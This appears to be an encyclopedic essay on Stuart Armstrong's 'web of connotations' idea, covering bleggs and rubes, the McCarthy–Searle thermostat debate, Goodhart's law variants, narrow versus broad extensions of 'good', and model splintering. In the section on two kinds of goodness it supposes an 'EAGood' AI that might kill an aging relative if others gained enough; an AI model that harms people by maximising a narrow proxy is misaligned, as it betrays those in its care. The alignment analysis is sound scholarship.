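# Stuart Armstrong's "web of connotations": how human concepts come apart outside typical situations

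## Before 2018: bleggs, rubes and the thermostat that may have beliefs

Stuart Armstrong is a mathematician and philosopher who worked at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. OECD.AI's profile, *Stuart Armstrong*, credits him with originating the "value extrapolation" approach to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. In September 2018 he argued on the discussion site LessWrong that a concept such as "good" or "belief" has a web of connotations, meaning the features that accompany it in typical human situations, including features nobody has listed. These features may not occur together in other situations, so an AI that always takes the action scoring highest on a simplified definition of the concept may lose whatever the definition left out. He drew on older examples, chiefly a sorting puzzle familiar to LessWrong readers and a 1980 dispute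 about whether thermostats have beliefs.

### Bleggs and rubes

The puzzle comes from *Disguised Queries* (2008), part of a series of essays about words by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist whose writing shaped the site. A new worker at a conveyor belt sorts blue egg-shaped objects, called bleggs, into one bin and red cubes, called rubes, into another. The worker soon notices that bleggs also have fur, give a little to the touch and are opaque, while rubes are smooth, hard and slightly translucent. Almost all bleggs glow faintly in the dark, and almost no rubes do. The sorting is worth paying for because bleggs contain vanadium and rubes contain palladium.

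Then a purple egg comes down the belt. It isn't blue, so it doesn't meet the stated definition of a blegg, but it is furred, flexible and opaque, and the supervisor sends it to the blegg bin without hesitation. Vanadium doesn't define a blegg either, because some bleggs lack it. About 98% of ordinary-looking bleggs contain vanadium and the other 2% contain palladium; the vanadium figure is 95% for purple bleggs and 92% for hard ones. "Is it a blegg?" can therefore stand for two questions with different answers. If the scanner finds palladium in an egg that looks like an ordinary blegg, a worker choosing a bin should treat it as a rube, but a worker guessing whether it will glow in the dark should treat it as a blegg, because such eggs glow as often as those with vanadium.

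In *How An Algorithm Feels From Inside*, Yudkowsky took the case further by having the worker check everything: the object is blue, egg-shaped, furred, flexible and opaque, it glows, and it contains palladium. The word "blegg" can't help the worker predict anything more. Yet people still feel that a question remains, and Yudkowsky traced the feeling to the way brains probably store categories. In one possible network, every feature connects directly to every other. Each unit corresponds to something the worker can test, but the number of connections grows with the square of the number of features, and the activity may never settle. In a second network, each feature connects only to a central "blegg or rube" unit. This design is fast, needs less computation and looks more like a brain, but the central unit can still waver after observation has fixed all the others, and from the inside this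 feels like an unanswered question about the object.

The same essay has an example closer to Armstrong's concern, the question of whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. In daily life, vibrations in the air and the experience of hearing occur together, and we use one word for both. In the empty forest, there are vibrations but no one hears them. Someone who knows this knows all there is to know about the case, but may still want to argue about whether there was a sound.

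But the question is empty only if the list of features is complete. In the factory example, it is complete because Yudkowsky made it up. Lists of the features of real things rarely are. As he observed in *Similarity Clusters*, no dictionary or encyclopedia has listed everything that humans have in common. When some of an object's features haven't been observed, calling it a blegg is a prediction about those features, which may be right or wrong.

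### Rules, examples and borders

An intensional definition explains a word by giving a rule in other words, as a dictionary does, while an extensional definition points to examples, as parents do with small children. Yudkowsky's *Extensions and Intensions* (2008) shows how each can fail on its own. If a speaker points at a single tiger and says "tiger", the listener may think the word means dangerous animals, male tigers or yellow things. If the speaker says "dangerous yellow-black striped animal" without pointing at anything, the listener may picture giant hornets. The concept is a pattern in the speaker's brain that classifies what the speaker sees, and it is far too large to put into a sentence. Giving both a rule and examples works better, but the listener still has to build the concept from them.

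Arbital's *Intension vs. extension*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, applies the distinction to machines. The intension of an AI's concept is the code or statistical pattern that decides whether something belongs, and the extension is whatever passes that test. A programmer who writes a rule for "respectful" and one who supplies a thousand labelled examples each face one half of the tiger problem, and neither has transferred the whole concept.

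In *Similarity Clusters*, Yudkowsky retells an old story about Plato's Academy. The philosophers defined a human as a featherless biped. Diogenes the Cynic brought them a plucked chicken, and they added broad nails to the definition. The original definition had correctly sorted every creature the Academy was likely to meet. It failed when someone had a reason to produce a creature that fit the definition but wasn't human.

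Scott Alexander's *The Categories Were Made For Man, Not Man For The Categories* (2014) argues that a definition can be inconvenient but not wrong. Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, imagines a visitor telling King Solomon that a whale is not a fish. Solomon's word for fish, *dag*, covers finned creatures that swim in the sea. Hearing about the whale's genes and tiny hairs doesn't change his mind, because he only needs to decide which ministry should run the production of whale oil, and the one that deals with *dag* has the ships. Alexander thinks there are facts about whether a whale has fins or hair, but no further fact about whether it is a fish. Most fish have all the usual fish features and most mammals have all the usual mammal features, so the borderline rarely matters, but somebody must decide cases like the whale and the lungfish by decree. He compares categories to national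 borders, which can serve a purpose badly but are "not objectively true or false". A category containing herring, dragonflies and asteroids would be stupid, since nobody could want it for anything, but it would not be an error. The essay's practical aim was to defend classifying transgender people by how they identify themselves.

Alexander later added a note to the essay, which *Containment Thread on the Motivation and Political Context* dates to December 2019. In it he denied that people can define words however they like without consequences. He said that usually only a few plausible definitions fit the territory, and that the penalties grow with distance from them. Armstrong's 2018 reply, that some definitions are simply wrong, was written before the note was added, and the two men disagree less than the slogan about borders would suggest.

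In the whale case, as Alexander describes it, biologists decree that animals are to be classified by genetics, regardless of their other characteristics. This does no harm, because nobody is trying to produce as many fish as possible under the genetic definition. But once an agent tries to produce more of whatever fits a category, the characteristics that the definition disregards may be lost. This bears directly on what Armstrong later said.

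### The thermostat

The debate over whether thermostats have beliefs began with John McCarthy, a Stanford computer scientist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he wrote that "machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs." He considered it legitimate to ascribe beliefs to a machine when doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps to predict, understand or repair the machine.

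McCarthy's thermostat turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the set temperature and on when it is a degree below, and makes no change in between. He used a predicate *B*(*s*, *p*), true when the machine in state *s* believes the sentence *p*. He ascribed only three possible beliefs to the thermostat: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. He also ascribed one goal to it, that the room should be OK. It has no beliefs about the weather, who won the battle of Waterloo, or its own beliefs. It need not understand the concept "too cold", because the inner structure of the sentence "the room is too cold" belongs to human language.

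*B* must also meet certain standards. The beliefs should change sensibly as information comes in and be reasonably consistent, the machine should mostly do what it believes will achieve its goals, and ascribing fewer beliefs is better than ascribing more. The last condition keeps stones from having beliefs. McCarthy admitted that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, and that he defended the case partly to provoke people who thought such talk sloppy. But he saw a modest benefit, since thermostats measure temperature by many different mechanisms and the three beliefs stay much the same across all of them.

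McCarthy's method matters more here than his example. Near the start of the paper, he proposed to ascribe mental qualities one at a time "instead of bundling them in a concept of mind", because the machines of his day had only a few such qualities and different machines had different ones. He also said he would not answer objections of the form "unless it also does X, it has no mental qualities".

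The Berkeley philosopher John Searle made an objection of that form the following year in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle 1980), which set out the Chinese room argument. In it, a man who knows no Chinese follows English instructions for matching Chinese symbols, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's although he understands none of them. One reply is that the man does not understand Chinese but the whole system does, including the rule book and scraps of paper. In answering it, Searle quotes McCarthy's sentence about the thermostat and concludes that the thermostat is not a candidate for having beliefs. He asks the reader to consider what it would take for the "hunk of metal on the wall" to have real ones. They would need direction of fit (a belief is supposed to match the world, whereas a desire is fulfilled when the world matches it), propositional content (a statement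 of what is believed) and conditions of satisfaction (what would have to be so for the belief to be true). They would also have to be capable of being strong or weak, anxious or secure, dogmatic, rational or superstitious, and of being "blind faiths or hesitant cogitations".

This is a thin argument, and Searle writes that he is asserting the point without arguing for it. In his view, the study of mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, so a theory that denies this is false. He adds one reason that has some force. If thermostats have beliefs, then perhaps livers and telephones do too, and researchers can no longer use a science of the mind to explain what distinguishes minds from everything else.

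McCarthy replied in a draft from April 1980, *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*. He wrote that he had never meant that all machinery has beliefs, only systems about which someone's knowledge is best expressed that way. If a child is told that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, the child will correctly expect the furnace to go off. He compared counting thermostats as believers to counting 0 and 1 as numbers. Nobody would need a number system just for those two, but the theory is better when it includes the simple cases.

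McCarthy is right on the narrow point: his criteria do exclude stones, and Searle stretched a remark about machines capable of solving problems to cover the light switch. McCarthy could even claim the first three items on Searle's list, since the thermostat's "too cold" is false when the room is warm, and its goal works in the opposite direction, by making the room match the setting. But he could not claim the rest, because someone who believes that the room is too hot may also open a window, take off a jumper, doubt the reading or look for the candle. The thermostat does none of these, and no one who knows how it works expects it to.

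We fully know how a thermostat works, so asking whether it really believes anything is about as empty as the question about the palladium egg in the blegg puzzle. Two labels, one for each kind of belief, would end the dispute. But McCarthy also wrote that ascribing mental qualities is most useful for systems whose structure is very incompletely known. When we say such a system has beliefs, we expect things of it that nobody has checked, and the items on Searle's list are typical examples. Armstrong sided with Searle for a similar reason.

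### Goodhart's law

Economists had noticed a similar failure in numerical measures. In 1975 Charles Goodhart observed that a pattern in statistical data tends to break down once "pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguished several mechanisms that are all called Goodhart's law. In their model, a regulator cares about a goal *G*(*s*), where *s* is the state of the world, but can act only on a proxy *M*(*s*). The regulator admits only states in which *M*(*s*) is at least some threshold *c*, and raising *c* means optimising harder.

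The mildest case, which they call regressional, requires only random error. If *M* is *G* plus noise, the states with the highest *M* score well partly because of lucky noise, so *G* will predictably fall short of *M*. *G* still rises on average, so the result is disappointing but not perverse. In the causal variety, the regulator's intervention breaks the link between *M* and *G*, as when a teacher raises grades by altering them. The adversarial variety requires a second party with different aims. The standard story is about colonial India, where the authorities supposedly paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

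The extremal variety is the one that resembles Armstrong's problem. People observed the relation between proxy and goal in ordinary states of the world, which may be quite unlike the states in which the proxy is extreme. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways the relation can fail in those extreme states. The first is that the proxy was always a simplification, and its error was too small to notice in the observed range. Suppose the goal is *x* − 0.01*x*² and all the observations lie between 0 and 1. The proxy *M* = *x* is then never off by more than 0.01, so an analyst could reasonably accept it. An optimiser that pushes *x* upwards raises the goal until *x* reaches 50, where the goal peaks at 25. The goal is back to zero when *x* is 100 and down to −200 when *x* is 200, while the proxy keeps rising.

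In the second way, the proxy is exactly right where people observed it, but the world follows a different rule elsewhere. *G* equals *M* + *x* up to some boundary *a*, and *M* + *y* beyond it. Wind gauges may read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for, so the link between recorded speed and storm damage changes at the top of the scale. Wind speed also depends on height differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer, and low-altitude data would not reveal the change, however carefully people studied it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, calls this form of the law especially scary because the optimiser's behaviour can change sharply between contexts, often with little or no warning.

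In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that the outcome of hard optimisation depends on the tail of the gap between goal and measure, that is, on how often very large discrepancies occur. They distinguish a weak law, under which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it harms the goal. Long tails make harm more likely. Typical cases contain few large discrepancies, so the shape of the tail is hard to learn from them.

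Manheim and Garrabrant also assume in their model that *G* has a value in every state, however strange, even if the regulator cannot see it. That is reasonable for storm damage, but less clearly so for "fish" or "good". People drew the boundaries of those concepts using ordinary cases, so in extreme cases there may be no correct value for a better proxy to measure.

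## The 2018 post: two ways to extend a concept

Armstrong wrote the post to prepare for a series on how a symbol inside an agent comes to stand for something in the world. He began with the thermostat dispute and sided with Searle, though he admitted that the dispute seems to be only about labels. He explained his view using the examples of chairs, football and goodness.

### Chairs, cows and football

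People know what a chair is from a rough rule, something like "something humans sit on", and from a huge number of remembered examples. They become unsure when Armstrong sits on the edge of a table or asks about a broken chair, and they usually respond by adding features to the rule and ruling on the odd cases one by one. He thinks some of these repairs are better than others, and that a definition is wrong if it doesn't approximate the boundary of the examples people have in mind. By that standard, a definition that makes a mobile phone a chair whenever someone sits on it is a bad one. Being a chair can also be a matter of degree. Someone might call the phone 5% of a chair while a person sits on it and 0.1% while a person talks into it. Other people might reasonably choose quite different numbers, but not every choice would be reasonable.

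Armstrong's test was his answer to Alexander's essay about whales and fish. It works for the phone because our examples of chairs are already enough to decide whether a phone is one. It helps much less with cases that resemble none of our examples. Two definitions that classify every familiar case the same way will both pass the test, however much they differ on other cases.

"Natural" is harder to define. Trees and animals are clearly natural, and swords and iPhones clearly aren't, but the natural landscapes of England are also highly artificial. A cow produced by genetic engineers is not natural. The same cow is arguably natural if breeders produce it by selection, and certainly natural if natural selection does. The answer is less clear if human activity created the selection pressure, whether accidentally, foreseeably or deliberately. Armstrong doubts that a good general definition exists,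 because most artificial things have a close counterpart that is arguably natural. He compares this to what happens when programmers forbid an AI from following one plan and it finds the most similar plan they forgot to forbid.

Armstrong suggests that philosophers could split "natural" into more useful ideas, starting by separating natural objects from objects that come about by natural methods. The word also still works within a small set of things, since people can easily say which of an oak tree, lice, an aircraft carrier and a window are natural. Similarly, players know what a game of football is, although the rules don't cover matches in space, or between superhumans with jetpacks who can clone themselves in under ten seconds. There may be no good definition of football for every possible situation, but people don't need one in typical human situations.

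People have to keep repairing their definitions as new situations arise. The definition of a Formula One car keeps getting more complicated, partly to stop the sport from becoming "racing rockets vaguely around a track". Armstrong sees the same difficulty in proposals to train an AI to be "respectful". Their proponents picture typical human situations and label behaviour as respectful or not. They seldom ask where the boundary should be once a powerful AI can act far outside those situations. Some write down a rule for respect, which Armstrong expects to become useless as soon as the AI leaves typical situations. Others expect the AI to learn the concept and extend the boundary itself. He thinks this is much better, but expects it to fail too, because he doubts that "respectful" has a meaningful definition across all situations.

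The people who regulate racing cars have a large advantage over the people who want a respectful AI, because they can look at a new kind of car, decide whether it spoils the sport, and change the definition before the next season.

### Two kinds of goodness

Armstrong then supposes that someone trustworthy has programmed an AI and promised that it is "good", and that even Yudkowsky is convinced. Armstrong asks whether he should let the AI take care of an aging relative.

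We expect a good person to be loyal, considerate, charitable, kind, truthful and honourable in all typical situations. These features form the web of connotations of "good". Armstrong also describes them as the features of central examples of good people, or as the features that most good people we can think of share. He points out that these features, unlike those of bleggs, have never been fully listed. Listing them would be the first step of a philosophical inquiry into goodness, and the inquirer would have to work from remembered examples.

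One way to extend "good" to new situations is to distil it. Following the philosopher Peter Singer, we might choose principles that we want a definition of good to satisfy, such as the principle that a victim's distance from us doesn't matter. Armstrong thinks this leads to something close to utilitarianism, the view that the best action is the one that produces the most pleasure or satisfies the most preferences overall. He calls the result "EAGood" because it appeals to effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can. This is a narrow extension, which keeps one or a few features of the concept and drops the others. An AI that maximised EAGood would be loyal or considerate only when that increased EAGood.

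The other way is to formalise all the connotations of "good", such as loyalty, consideration and charity, then combine the definitions and generalise the combination. Armstrong calls the result "MundaneGood", a broad extension, and says it is much harder to produce. The two versions overlap in typical human situations because their makers designed them to fit the same cases, and most people who are EAGood are also MundaneGood. Their ordinary conduct is therefore little evidence of which version they would follow in an extraordinary case.

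Armstrong thinks the relative would be safe with a MundaneGood AI, because a good human in that role would do their best to help. An EAGood AI would help only if doing so increased human utility, perhaps by leading the family to trust it. It might kill the relative quickly if everyone else gained enough. But Armstrong adds that an EAGood AI is more likely to be helping the relative before anyone asks.

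He then generalises the claim. Let *X* be a concept, *NX* a narrow extension of it and *BX* a broad one. An *NX*-maximiser's behaviour in untypical situations is hard to predict, but we can use our intuitions about *X* to predict what a *BX*-maximiser will do. He expects that a *BX*-maximiser will probably keep every unstated feature of *X*, even those nobody has thought of.

An EAGood AI follows a simpler rule than a MundaneGood AI, but its actions are harder to predict. Anyone who knows the rule knows what the AI is aiming at. To know whether it will keep a frail man alive, though, you would have to work out the effects on everybody else, and the AI may be much better at that than you are. For a MundaneGood AI, you could ask what a good nurse would do.

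### What Searle got right

Armstrong reads McCarthy as extending "belief" narrowly, to mean roughly something inside an agent that varies with the truth of a statement about the outside world. On this definition, the right wires from a thermometer can simply be labelled "belief about temperature". Searle used "belief" broadly, so the thermostat didn't qualify because it lacked the web of connotations that goes with human beliefs.

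Armstrong thinks the question behind McCarthy and Searle's dispute was whether McCarthy's definition is enough to design an agent that can reason like a human. Neither man's definition mentions this ability, so it is an implicit feature, and implicit features are more likely to survive in a broad definition than in a narrow one. He concludes that McCarthy's definition was unlikely to lead to a successful AI, and that Searle was right, partly for the right reasons.

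Armstrong's evidence is the failure of symbolic AI, the attempt to build intelligence out of explicit symbols and rules. This is weak support. McCarthy was saying when people may ascribe beliefs to a machine, and he did not claim that three beliefs and a goal would make it reason like a person. Armstrong also mentions Cyc, a long-running project to write down common-sense knowledge in a form computers can use, which he describes as essentially an attempt to formalise the whole web of connotations of standard concepts. But Cyc was itself symbolic AI. If symbolic AI failed, that counts against writing out webs by hand, which is the first step of MundaneGood, as well as against narrow definitions.

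He sensibly adds that a true AI would not need every item on Searle's list, such as nervous or superstitious beliefs. But some of the web may be necessary, and the more of it an agent has, the more likely it is to reason as a human can. Ordinary objects can also lack some of their connotations. Armstrong's examples for "car" include burning carbon-based fuel and generally going slower than 150 km/h, yet electric cars and racing cars are still cars. He gives no way to tell in advance which connotations something can lack and still fit the concept.

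In an aside on the Chinese room, Armstrong uses the same idea against Searle. The whole system answers as a native speaker would, so it must contain something that corresponds to flawed human memory, the usual emotions, and the varieties of belief that Searle said a thermostat lacked. Armstrong counts the room as a broad model of a human mind, and thinks Searle made it look narrow by drawing attention to the man shuffling symbols.

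### The missing rule for combining features

Armstrong says that the makers of MundaneGood should combine the definitions of loyalty, kindness and the rest, but he doesn't say how. An example, which is not his, shows how much the method matters. Suppose that each of an AI's options has a score for welfare and a score for loyalty. One AI maximises welfare alone, which is a narrow extension of "good". Two others attempt a broad extension. The first maximises the sum of the two scores, and the second maximises the lower score.

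| Option (welfare, loyalty) | Welfare alone | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| (2, 2) | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| (3, 3) | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| (10, −5) | 10 | 5 | −5 |
| (12, −5) | 12 | 7 | −5 |

The first three options stand for typical situations, in which welfare and loyalty rise together. If these are the only options, all three AIs choose (3, 3), and an observer couldn't tell them apart. If we add (10, −5), a large gain in welfare through a serious betrayal, the first AI takes it. The second stays with (3, 3), because 3 + 3 is more than 10 − 5, and the third also stays with (3, 3). This is the difference Armstrong describes between EAGood and MundaneGood.

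But if the betrayal's welfare score rises from 10 to 12, the second AI chooses it too, since 7 is more than 6. Only the AI that uses the lower score still rejects it. However, that AI would also choose (3, 3) over (100, 2.9), giving up an enormous gain in welfare to avoid a trivial loss of loyalty.

The units also matter. If the designers had doubled every loyalty score, (3, 3) would have become (3, 6), with a sum of 9, and (12, −5) would have become (12, −10), with a sum of 2. The second AI would then refuse the betrayal. The designers can't use the typical options to choose the units, because those options rank in the same order either way. So "broad" specifies little until someone has chosen a rule and a scale, and we have firm intuitions only about typical situations, which don't determine either choice.

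### Whether unlisted features survive

Armstrong's argument depends most on the claim that a broad extension will probably preserve features that nobody listed. Suppose honesty also matters in the example, but the designers forgot to list it. In the typical options, honesty has the same score as the other two features, so it rises whenever they do. Then a new option appears with 6 for welfare, 4 for loyalty and −8 for honesty. Its listed scores add up to 10 and the lower of them is 4, so both broad AIs prefer it to (3, 3), even though it scores badly on honesty. A broad extension preserves an unlisted feature only as long as that feature stays correlated with the listed ones, and a new kind of situation may break that correlation.

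The claim still has some merit, because features that go together often have a common cause. A nurse who is loyal, considerate and truthful is probably patient too, since the same temperament and upbringing produce all four traits, and this may hold even in a strange hospital. An AI built from separate definitions of loyalty, consideration and truthfulness has no such temperament, so it is less certain to be patient.

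Each feature listed in the broad extension rules out some of the options in which things go badly wrong, as the loyalty score did with (10, −5). This is a reason to think that more of the web will survive under a broad extension than under a narrow one. It doesn't support Armstrong's stronger claim that a *BX*-maximiser is likely to have *all* the implicit features. If 50 unlisted features each had an independent 95% chance of surviving, the chance that all of them survived would be about 8%. Common causes would raise that figure, but we don't know by how much in a situation that nobody has met.

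Armstrong's sequel, *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically* (2018), illustrates the difficulty with a hypothetical neural network that learns from pictures of black cats and white dogs. In those pictures, "black" and "cat" are synonyms, and it makes no sense to ask which of them the network has learned. Among real animals, the web of "cat" includes having paws and giving birth to live young, but not being black. Having fur is less a part of it than it used to be, and giving birth may become less so within a century or so, if artificial wombs produce most cats. A concept therefore has a web only relative to some set of situations. Designers who want to preserve the web of "good" must first decide which situations to take it from, and expect some of its features to drop out later, which may or may not be harmful.

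The sequel also describes a narrow extension that turned out well, from the feeling of heat to temperature. Fever, anger or coming in from the cold can distort the feeling. Temperature matches it rather badly, but has a rigorous definition, and science is better off for it. Nobody minds that temperature leaves out part of the original concept, because people still have the feeling. In the case of the aging relative, however, the narrow extension left out the features the family needed.

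Armstrong discusses two sources of trouble, novel situations and maximisers, without separating them. He does not state a law like Goodhart's, that optimisation breaks correlations. Artificial wombs would change the web of "cat" even if nobody were maximising anything, and a welfare-maximiser whose only options are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) does no harm. The danger is greatest when both are present, because a maximiser will pick (10, −5) if it is available, even among a thousand ordinary options.

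### A chair for a hamster

One reader objected that Armstrong's test for wrong definitions privileges a human point of view. A phone is a bad chair for a human, but it might be an excellent chair for "a biped the size of a hamster". The reader suspected that Armstrong was relying on assumptions that are reasonable in normal circumstances but don't hold for minds in general. Armstrong replied that he had done this deliberately, because he was trying to work out human values and so human ways of seeing the world would generally be the most relevant.

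The reader thought a better model of human values would be fine but not enough, because an AI with a very alien mind might not be able to reason about "values" in such a specifically human sense. The reader wanted a more general concept that people and AIs could share, and called its instances "axias". Judging by that word, the reader was probably Gordon Seidoh Worley. Earlier that year, in *Prioritization Consequences of "Formally Stating the AI Alignment Problem"*, Worley (2018) had summarised his work on approaches to alignment that don't rest on decision theory, including one based on axiology, the study of value.

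Armstrong's reply is adequate for chairs and for the aging relative. If the question is whether an AI will be good to someone's grandmother, the human concept of "good" is the one that matters, however parochial. The reader's second point is harder to dismiss, because an AI must represent the human concept somehow, and its categories may not include loyalty or kindness.

### Where the lines divide

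Later the same month, Alexander used statistics to describe a similar problem in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018). Grip strength and arm strength are strongly correlated, but the person with the strongest arm rarely has the strongest grip. He thinks happiness works the same way. Scandinavian countries rank first when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they report positive emotion, and African countries when they report a sense of meaning. A child who learns the word "happy" from examples, such as a contented millionaire who is happy and a prisoner in chronic pain who isn't, can't tell which of these three things it means. Two adults may agree on 99.9% of questions about happiness, never notice that their concepts differ, and then disagree over whether Finland or Costa Rica is happier.

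For morality he replaces the scatter plot with a map of the San Francisco Bay Area's trains. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland it doesn't matter which line you take. After that, one line goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map. Similarly, stealing from the poor is bad and giving to charity is good under either utilitarianism or a religious morality. But taken to extremes, utilitarianism would lead to a universe filled with rats on heroin, and a religious morality would lead to everyone singing praise forever. Followers of each would find the other's result abominable.

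Armstrong calls the broad extension much harder, but Alexander suspects it may be impossible. His moral intuition is to follow all the lines at once, which is roughly what MundaneGood requires, and nobody can do that past West Oakland. In terms of the two scores, suppose the only options left are (12, −5) and (−5, 12). Each keeps one feature and ruins the other, and no rule for combining the scores will make (3, 3) available again.

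A commenter on Alexander's essay proposed writing down a utility function for each moral line, scaling the functions so that they roughly agree in ordinary cases, and choosing the option whose worst expected score is highest. The commenter said that this would at least guarantee an outcome no worse than the ordinary world. That is true only while something like the ordinary world remains an option, and only for the moral lines that somebody has thought to include. Another commenter concluded instead that people should keep the world within the range where their morality works and extend that range slowly.

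How often different ways of extending a concept diverge is an empirical question. *The goal should be to cause the future to be great*, a later contribution to the debate, accepts that correlations tend to break at extremes, and that we should therefore expect more moral disagreement. But it points out that not all correlations do. Human brains are very similar, and people have converged a good deal on morality even though modern life is already extreme by the standards of our evolutionary past. Where two value systems do conflict, their holders can negotiate a compromise. This is some reason to hope that "good" can be extended further than "natural", though past changes were gradual and people could adjust their concepts along the way.

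Armstrong speculated in his post that moral realists, who believe that there are moral facts, differ from everyone else mostly in expecting definitions of moral categories to extend well rather than badly. Alexander says something close to this when he calls the dividing lines a problem only for subjectivists like himself, since those who believe in moral facts can just do whatever is actually ethical. But a realist could think that ordinary human usage is a poor guide to moral facts in strange cases. A realist who wanted to build a good AI would also still have to convey what "good" means, using the same rules and examples as anyone else.

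## 2018 to 2020: from connotations to model splintering

Anyone who wants a machine to act on the concept "good" needs a way to tell whether anything inside the machine stands for goodness. This is a case of the symbol grounding problem, the question of what makes an internal symbol or variable stand for something in the world. In *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically*, Armstrong replaced the general question with a test of prediction. A variable *X* inside an agent is a symbol for a variable *x* in the world, within a set of environments *E*, if and only if knowing *X* lets someone predict *x* well in those environments. One measure of how well is mutual information, the number of bits of information that one variable provides about the other.

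The definition includes *E* because arguments about understanding usually depend on it. One side describes a setting in which the variable tracks its object, and the other replies with a setting in which it doesn't.

### What a thermostat measures

Suppose the network that learned from black cats and white dogs saw equal numbers of each, and that it responds to colour. On those pictures, its output gives one bit of information about colour and one bit about species, which is all there is to know about either, so the output is a symbol for both. If the pictures also include white cats and black dogs, with all four combinations equally common, the output still gives one bit about colour but nothing about species. Armstrong thought the errors of image classifiers showed that no network in 2018 had an internal variable that corresponded well to "cat" in the real world.

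The thermostat fails in the same way. In a laboratory, its reading matches both the temperature of the room and the current in the wire from its thermometer, so temperature and current belong to each other's webs of connotations. In ordinary life, somebody may leave the thermometer in the sun or replace the wire. The reading then no longer matches the temperature but still matches the current, and Armstrong concludes that the thermostat is better described as measuring current. A person who wanted the right temperature would move the thermometer into the shade.

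He then adds adversaries. A rather stupid one can fool the thermostat but usually not the person. A very intelligent one can fool the person too, though perhaps not a superintelligent robot, and even the robot must fail in some environments. Armstrong is unsure whether the deceived person has stopped understanding temperature. The person could correct the mistake if given the right information, whereas no information would help the thermostat.

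Armstrong later switched to the example of detecting an intruder in a greenhouse, because people don't sense temperature very finely. He used the new example to point out that detection abilities can't be strictly ranked. A heat-sensing camera is generally harder to fool than a door alarm, but a burglar who sprays paint on the camera's lens and then walks in through the door will set off only the alarm.

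One reader objected that the definition takes the variables for granted and so assumes what it was supposed to explain. A child understands cups by using them, long before learning the word for them. The objection is fair if the aim is a theory of meaning, but Armstrong's aim was narrower. *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified* (2020) argues that symbol grounding is a practical issue, not an abstract philosophical one.

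Even as a practical test, the definition is too broad, because a stone's warmth predicts the temperature of the room it has been lying in. McCarthy had a condition that ruled out beliefs in stones, but Armstrong's definition excludes them only if stones don't count as agents. Armstrong recognised a related problem, that someone free to choose the internal variable can construct a complicated one that happens to predict almost anything.

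The test also requires *x* to have a definite value. Armstrong wrote that before saying an agent misunderstands "good" in a strange environment, we should check that "good" is unambiguous there. In his 2019 research agenda, a plan for combining a person's preferences into one function for an AI to maximise, he left hard questions of meaning, such as which physical systems have pleasant experiences, to symbol grounding and especially to the web of connotations, although the web still had no formal definition.

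### Models and refinements

In August 2020 Armstrong formalized what he called model splintering, which he likened to the web of connotations breaking down. Model splintering happens when an AI or a person moves to a new model of the world and a concept or goal defined in the old model no longer clearly applies.

Armstrong focused on the move from one imperfect model to another because he thought researchers had neglected it. They usually start from an ideal and try to approximate it. One such ideal is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of its observations. It changes the programs' probabilities after every observation, so it could move from classical to quantum physics without any sign that this update differed from the others. Nobody has such an ideal for morality. People start with rules of thumb and extend them when they have to.

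Armstrong writes a model as *M* = {*F*, *E*, *Q*}. *F* is a set of features, *E* is the set of environments in which the model is roughly valid, and *Q* is a probability distribution that lets us infer some features from others. For an ideal gas, *F* contains pressure, volume, temperature and amount of substance, *E* contains the ordinary conditions in which the ideal gas law works, and *Q* expresses the law.

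A refinement *M*′ = {*F*′, *E*′, *Q*′} covers the same environments and is better by some standard, such as accuracy or simplicity. A map *q* takes some of the environments in *E*′ onto *E*, so each old environment corresponds to one or more new ones. One refinement of the gas model adds a feature, the volume that a mole of the gas's molecules takes up. The new model can then use the van der Waals equation, which gives different results for different gases. The map *q* drops the added feature.

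Suppose an AI has a reward function *R* defined on the old features. A refactoring of *R* is a reward function *R*′ on the new features that agrees with *R* wherever *R* applied, so that *R*′(*e*′) = *R*(*q*(*e*′)) for every new environment *e*′ that corresponds to an old one. For example, suppose *R* counts red objects in the blegg factory. If the AI's refined model also includes shape and glow, counting only the cubes, only the smooth objects or only the dark ones gives the same total, as does any weighted sum of the four counts whose weights add up to 1.

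This does no harm as long as the features occur together. Armstrong adds two shades of purple to the model, one found only on rubes and the other only on bleggs, and the refactorings still give the same result for every object. He then adds a single red, furred, dark cube to a billion rubes and a trillion bleggs. A count of red objects includes this cube but a count of smooth objects doesn't, so the reward has splintered.

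This definition is too broad, because any new object would splinter every reward. If the new object is an ordinary rube, for example, one function could count all red objects and another could count all of them except the new one, and both would agree with the original reward on the old objects. Armstrong therefore considers only "natural" refactorings, which approximately match the old reward where it applied and can be defined simply in terms of the new features. A reward splinters if it has several natural refactorings that disagree, or if it has none.

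Armstrong admits that "simply" and "approximately" are weaselly terms, and suggests measuring degrees of splintering. Simplicity also depends on the features chosen. A rule that is short in terms of "temperature" may be longer in terms of "divergence from standard temperature". The simplest continuation may also be wrong. A commenter imagined a factory manager who keeps one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors. A sorting robot should leave those two alone, but the naturalness condition rules out such odd exceptions. The 2018 post had no rule for combining features into a broad extension, and in the formal version much of the same difficulty remains in deciding what counts as "natural".

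The order of the steps also matters. Suppose all red training objects are cubes, but the AI's model records only colour. If the AI first moves to a world where colour and shape vary separately, its reward still counts red objects. If it then adds shape to its model, it still counts red objects, and neither step looks like splintering. But comparing the final model directly with the training model shows that the original reward could have meant red objects or cubes. Armstrong concludes that an AI should always check for splintering by comparing its current model with the training model, not with its most recent version.

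### A reward for blue cubes

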